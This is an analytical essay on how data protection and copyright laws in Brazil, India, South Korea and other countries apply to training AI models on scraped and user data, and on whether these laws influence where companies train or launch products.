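Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society, a Rio de Janeiro think tank, predicted in July 2024 that the ANPD's order would "very likely" encourage other companies to be less open about how they use data. He argued that Meta had been punished for being the only large technology company to announce clearly and in advance that it would train on data from its platforms, according to Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024). The incentive he described is real, because regulators can more easily act against a company that announces its plans.

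By contrast, most later disclosures gave people more information. LinkedIn announced its change more than six weeks before it took effect, and Microsoft lists the countries where it doesn't train. Tao and colleagues found that developers often added public internet data to the sources their policies mention. In February 2025 Anthropic stated explicitly that it processes the data of people who don't use its services. Meta also had to tell Brazilians more before it could resume training on their data.

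Lemos also leaves out the ANPD's objections, which were that Meta had announced its plans where few Brazilians would look and had hidden the opt-out behind several menus. Companies could learn from the order to give better notice, but some might instead conclude that saying nothing is safer, because developers that had announced nothing received no order.

His prediction holds up better for scraped data. Developers describe it by broad category, and it took a three-year investigation to establish how much of the data for OpenAI's older models was scraped. OpenAI disclosed more in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* because a different kind of law, in California, requires developers to describe their training data. That duty applies whether or not a developer has attracted a regulator's attention, so staying quiet gives it no advantage. Openness did not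 generally fall after the Brazilian order, though nobody can know what companies would have disclosed without it.

### Who gains when the law asks who published the data

India's exclusion, and to a lesser extent the rules in Canada, China, Japan and Türkiye, depend on who made the data public. A platform can determine this far more easily than a developer that crawls the web. If the nurse had posted her phone number on a social network, the company could see which account the post came from and might find the same number in her account details. It could also ask for her consent, email her a notice, and leave out users who gave an age under 18. A developer that found a copy of the post elsewhere could do none of this reliably. The platform's records would help less with the post about the colleague's illness, because it concerns someone other than the person who posted it.

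Singapore's rule gives platforms less of an advantage, because a crawler can also check whether a page is open to the public.

Licensing is of limited help. A newspaper can license the copyright in its articles, but it can't consent for the people it writes about, and India's Act usually covers its reports. A newspaper's archive is more useful in Japan, where a developer may collect sensitive data that a news organisation has made public. In India, the most useful licence would come from a source such as a forum that records which member wrote each post.

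OpenAI has pointed out that, unlike larger companies, it has no corpus collected over decades and relies mainly on public information. It now also has its users' conversations, so a developer with a successful chatbot can build up the kind of data it once lacked. A new company has neither a decades-old corpus nor users' conversations.

Much of the cost of compliance is also fixed. If legal advice, tracing sources and building filters cost $2 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.2% of a billion-dollar training budget but 40% of a $5 million one. Small developers often train on public corpora that others assembled, and they may become controllers of data whose origin they can't trace.

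Start-ups can use OpenAI's published filter to detect personal data instead of building their own tool, and can adapt an existing model instead of crawling the web. Regulators have mostly pursued large companies, although Scatter Lab, the one developer fined mainly over training, was a start-up. IAMAI, the Indian industry group, plausibly claims that restrictions burden start-ups most, but the exemption it sought would also have covered its largest members.

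## Do these laws push developers towards particular countries?

These laws give developers only weak reasons to train a model in one country instead of another. Most duties depend on where a developer offers its product or whose data it uses, and moving the training changes neither. Developers can avoid a law more easily by keeping a product out of a country or leaving its residents' data out of a corpus, and companies have done both. India is a partial exception, because its rules on outsourced work and copyright depend on where the work happens.

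### A developer with no local office

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot in the United States on a crawl that includes the nurse's page. The people on the page live in India, Brazil or South Korea, and the developer has no office in any of these countries.

Section 3 of India's Act, as published on India Code, covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. If a developer offers its chatbot to people in India, the Act probably covers the training, because the trained model is the product being offered. A developer that launched in India years after training could argue that the training had no connection with the launch. If a developer trains abroad and offers nothing in India, the Act doesn't apply, even if every page in the corpus is about Indians. A 2022 draft would also have covered profiling people in India from abroad, but Parliament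 left that out of the final text.

The Act also covers processing inside India, but copying a page from a server in Mumbai probably doesn't count, though someone could argue otherwise. The crawler collects the data on computers abroad, and Parliament would have had little need for a separate rule on foreign processing if every visit to an Indian server counted as processing in India.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, reaches further. Under Article 3, in the official text that Brazil's Presidency publishes, the law applies to data collected in Brazil, wherever the controller is based and wherever the data is located. Data counts as collected in Brazil if the data subject was there at the time. The developer has to comply even if it never offers Brazilians anything. Read literally, the rule covers a French tourist who was in Rio on the day of the crawl but not a Brazilian who was in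 Lisbon. A crawler cannot check where people were, so a developer has to assume that the LGPD covers part of any general crawl.

South Korea's PIPA has no provision on its territorial reach, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), although the country's AI Framework Act does. The Korean regulator, the PIPC, set out its view in an April 2024 handbook. As Shin & Kim summarise it, PIPA applies to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in Korea, that can foresee a "direct and significant" impact on them, or that has a place of business there whose work is relevant to the processing. As an example of the second case, the handbook gives a foreign company that receives Koreans' data from Korean companies to develop an AI model.

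The example doesn't quite fit a scraper, which takes the data without any Korean company's involvement. A chatbot that repeats the colleague's illness could have a significant impact on her, but the handbook doesn't explain how to measure impact. Ko, Chae and Son, lawyers at Lee & Ko, write in *Doing business in Korea* that PIPA is generally read more broadly, as covering any foreign entity that processes the data of Korean nationals or residents. On that view, the developer has to comply whatever it sells.

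| The developer trains abroad and | India | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers its chatbot to residents | Act applies, except to data the exclusion covers | LGPD applies | PIPA applies |
| offers residents nothing | Act doesn't apply | LGPD applies | Unclear |

Staying out of the market therefore works best as a way to avoid the law in India. It may also work in South Korea, where the handbook treats a shopping site that blocks Korean internet addresses as outside PIPA, even if some Koreans get around the block. In Brazil it makes no difference under the text of the law. Canadian courts similarly found that Canadian privacy law applied to Clearview, which had left the country but was still collecting images of Canadians' faces.

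### When a foreign company refuses to answer

A regulator may have no practical way to enforce its law against a company abroad. Since 2020 the PIPC has asked Umanle, the operator of the Korean-language site Namuwiki, for documents about its privacy policy and about users who couldn't delete their accounts. Umanle, reportedly based in Paraguay, replied that it had no duty to comply with Korean law. Asia Business Daily's *Why Is the Personal Information Protection Commission Targeting "Namuwiki"?* reports that the PIPC filed a police complaint in December 2025, its first for this kind of refusal. One commissioner suggested seizing the advertising money that Google pays the site.

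Korean law clearly applied to Namuwiki, since most of its users are Korean, but its operator was abroad and could ignore the requests. The PIPC is now prepared to contact Electronic Times, which formed a Korean joint venture with Namuwiki in 2019. Since October 2025, foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a trillion won in annual revenue, have had to choose their Korean representative from among local companies that they set up or control. This gives the PIPC leverage over a large developer with a Seoul subsidiary, but little over a small one with no Korean business. A Chambers guide notes that enforcement against foreign companies with no presence in India is also difficult.

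Brazil's law has a wide reach on paper, but that probably matters less in practice. The ANPD could enforce an order against Meta because Meta earns money in Brazil. A developer that scrapes Brazilian pages but sells nothing in Brazil could ignore the agency for years.

### Foreigners' data processed in India

India's law makes some outsourced data processing easier to do there. When someone based in India processes the data of people outside the country under a contract with someone abroad, section 17(1)(d) lifts most of the Act's duties, including those on consent, notice, children's data and breach reports. It also removes data principals' rights and the limits on transfers. The controller, usually the foreign client, must still take reasonable security safeguards and is responsible for its contractor's work.

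An Indian firm could therefore label photographs of Americans for a Californian laboratory without the Americans' consent. It could also train the model, because the section covers any processing. A contract between a foreign developer and its own Indian subsidiary seems to qualify too, since the two companies are separate legal persons.

The exemption in section 17(1)(d) works badly for a web corpus, which mixes data about people from many countries. India and the United States were the most common countries among the résumés that researchers traced in CommonPool. The exemption would cover the résumés of people living in the United States but not those of people living in India, so a developer would have to separate them. It also doesn't cover an Indian start-up that trains its own chatbot on foreign pages, because the start-up has no foreign client. The start-up would need consent or another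 ground for data that the Act covers, while a contractor doing the same work for an American company would not.

Morrison Foerster's *Get Ready for India's New Data Privacy Law* says the exemption for outsourced work is meant to protect India's outsourcing industry from multiple, possibly conflicting privacy rules. The client's own law still applies, so a European developer that sends work to Bengaluru avoids one layer of compliance but remains bound by the GDPR.

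Clifford Chance's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2023) predicts that India's exemption will probably prevent the EU from recognising the country's law as adequate, a status that lets European companies send personal data to a country without extra safeguards. Brazil's equivalent exemption is narrower. The LGPD exempts foreign data only if Brazilian controllers don't receive it, it goes to no country other than its origin, and the country of origin protects data adequately.

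### Moving data out

Section 16 of India's Act permits transfers abroad except to countries the government has restricted. A chatbot company with valid consent could send its Indian users' conversations to an American data centre without a separate ground for the transfer. To send South Korean users' conversations there, it would need one of the grounds that Ko and colleagues list: consent, a law or treaty, outsourcing or storage needed for a contract with the user, a certified recipient, or a destination that the PIPC considers adequate. The PIPC can also order a company to stop sending data.

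Rules on transferring data abroad affect where a company can train on its own users' data more than where it can train on scraped pages. A crawler outside the country collects pages directly, which may not count as a transfer under the law.

India's openness is limited by the Rules of November 2025, which let the government name kinds of personal data that "significant" controllers must keep in the country. Meta had objected to possible localisation requirements seven months earlier, according to Storyboard18's *Meta raises concerns over DPDP Act clauses, citing curbs on minor profiling* (2025). If the government uses this power, some companies will have to store that data in India and perhaps train on it there, whether or not they find the country attractive.

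### The argument that India could attract training

On 12 April 2025, a day after that report, Meta's Sunil Abraham suggested that India's Parliament might have left out public data to allow model training, according to Pandey. He conceded that companies can't easily verify who published a given item, and proposed "a small modification" that would let them check only whether someone had made the data public legally. With that change and a provision of the Copyright Act, he said, some people believe India would be "perhaps the most friendly jurisdiction on the whole planet" for data centres and training.

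Abraham's proposal would change India's test substantially, making it similar to China's but without the Chinese right to refuse. The Act would no longer cover an ordinary newspaper report about someone's illness, though it would still cover the leaked patient names. The proposal also implies that the present exclusion isn't enough to make India the friendliest place to train AI models.

More importantly, the exclusion doesn't depend on where a developer trains. Data that a person published herself is outside the Act whether the developer copies it in Bengaluru or in California. Lawyers writing for the International Bar Association see a possible competitive edge for training "within the Indian ecosystem", but a Californian developer with Indian customers gets the same benefit without moving. The exclusion does remove an obstacle for companies that want to train in India for other reasons,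 such as lower engineering salaries or a government subsidy.

IAMAI, the industry group, made a more defensive argument when it asked for an exemption. According to Nagar (2025), in *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*, it told the government that the United States and China had made a concerted effort to keep data protection burdens on AI companies light, and that Indian companies might become less competitive. (The passage Nagar quotes also limits the interim exemption to publicly available data, so the request was narrower than the shorter quotation in Business Today suggested. It would not have covered hospital records or private messages.)

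The comparison with China is weak for public data. Chinese law lets people refuse the use of such data, and it doesn't waive consent for information that someone disclosed unlawfully. The American comparison is fairer, since some state laws also exclude much public information. IAMAI has a point about Indian start-ups that sell only to Americans. They must follow India's Act because they process data in India, while American rivals with the same customers need not. Both face the same law for customers in India.

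### Copyright depends more on place

Section 52(1)(c) of India's Copyright Act, which Abraham cited, permits "transient or incidental" storage of a work for the purpose of providing links, access or integration, unless the rights holder has expressly prohibited it. Sneha Jain, a lawyer quoted by Pandey, explained how it might cover training: if training itself transforms the work and so doesn't infringe, storing copies along the way doesn't either. This reasoning is hard to apply to actual training, because developers often keep a corpus for years and use it for several models. It also takes for granted its main premise, that training is lawful.

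Copyright law is more likely than privacy law to influence where companies train, because a country's copyright law generally governs copying done on its territory. A developer that copies works in India needs a defence under Indian law, wherever the authors live.

On 8 December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper recommending a mandatory blanket licence for training AI on copyrighted works. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, but would owe the owners royalties set by law. The committee behind the paper rejected both a free exception for text and data mining, which technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*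 (2025) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

The committee also doubted that section 52 protects training. Mondaq's *Techticker Issue 73* (2025) reports the committee's view that India's fair dealing rules are narrow and that no Indian court has recognised a blanket exemption for extracting statistical patterns. The Delhi High Court refused an injunction against OpenAI in July 2026, which gives developers some comfort, but the department's view still matters if the government legislates.

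Developers would owe royalties only when they launch a product commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). A single body would collect them. The department planned a second paper on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, probably followed by an amendment to the Copyright Act, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The proposal was still drawing criticism in May 2026, including in Scaria's analysis of the royalty plan, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026).

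Under the proposal, a company that trained in India could use every lawfully accessible page, because no publisher could refuse. But it would lose the chance to use them for free, which was half of Abraham's case. The effect on location would depend on what triggers the royalty. If Parliament charged it on copying in India, developers could avoid it by training elsewhere, but a royalty on sales in India would apply wherever they trained.

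The nurse could claim royalties for her blog posts but could not keep them out of a model, which the Brazilian Senate's bill would let her do.

### The critics' answer

Critics of India's exclusion reply that loose rules alone don't make a legal system attractive. An IAPP article argues that the exclusion, the government's insistence on consent and the overlapping information technology rules create "more confusion than clarity" and risk pushing innovation into legal grey zones. This is a serious objection because companies planning to spend billions on a data centre usually care about predictable rules, but the article doesn't show that any company has stayed away.

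Singh also points out that India's Act doesn't define anonymisation, so there is no standard for checking a developer's claim that its corpus is anonymised. Under the EU's July 2026 guidelines, data is anonymous only if nobody can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer who the person is. Singh would begin with transparency duties instead of consent. These duties would cost developers much less and give European regulators and customers something to examine.

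### Products held back

The clearest effects so far are on where and when companies release products. In July 2024, two weeks after the ANPD's order, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated with the agency. The order didn't require this, because it dealt with training and not with the tools. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Brazil that October, after the agency accepted the company's safeguards. The suspension may have been caution about a hostile regulator, or a way of showing Brazilians what they would lose under strict enforcement.

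Google's chatbot Bard shows how hard it is to tell whether privacy law is the reason a company keeps a product out of a country. When Google opened Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, it left out Canada, where the privacy commissioners were investigating OpenAI. Canadians got access only in February 2024. During that time, Google was also fighting a Canadian law that would make it pay news publishers.

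Meta postponed the EU launch of its assistant in June 2024 after regulators objected to the company's training plans. It argued that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. In March 2025 it released a limited version there, about two months before it began training on Europeans' public posts. Meta evidently didn't need local data to launch, though the data may have improved the product.

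Each of these cases changed where a company sold its product or whose data it used, and none involved moving training to another country. A company can also sell in a country without training on data from users there, as Microsoft does with Copilot in Brazil and South Korea.

### Reasons for choosing a site

Companies discussing investment in India tend to emphasise things other than its data law. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, describing the project in terms of computing capacity, energy supply and undersea cables. Meta's policy chief, Kevin Martin, called India's AI talent unparalleled in a March 2026 interview, but his comments on the data protection Act were about its burdens. *Meta Flags DPDP Compliance Timeline Concerns* (Aryan, 2026) reports that he objected to a government proposal to shorten some compliance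 deadlines from 18 months to 12. Companies have reasons to stress jobs and infrastructure in public, so these statements don't rule out that the law also influenced their decisions. A new data centre may also be used mostly to answer users' questions, with the training done elsewhere.

Governments act as though data rules affect competitiveness. The chair of South Korea's PIPC, Kyung Hee Song, defended the August 2026 amendment by pointing to an era in which AI development "leads to national competitiveness". But the amendment benefits companies that already hold Korean data lawfully, so a foreign developer without that data would gain little by moving its computers to Seoul.

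The best measurements of how companies respond to privacy law come from Europe. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud provider and found that, after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The drop is substantial, but it isn't direct evidence that anyone moved work abroad, because the study measured how much data firms kept and used. The records also predate the boom in training large models, whose developers can choose a site for its electricity and connect to it from anywhere.
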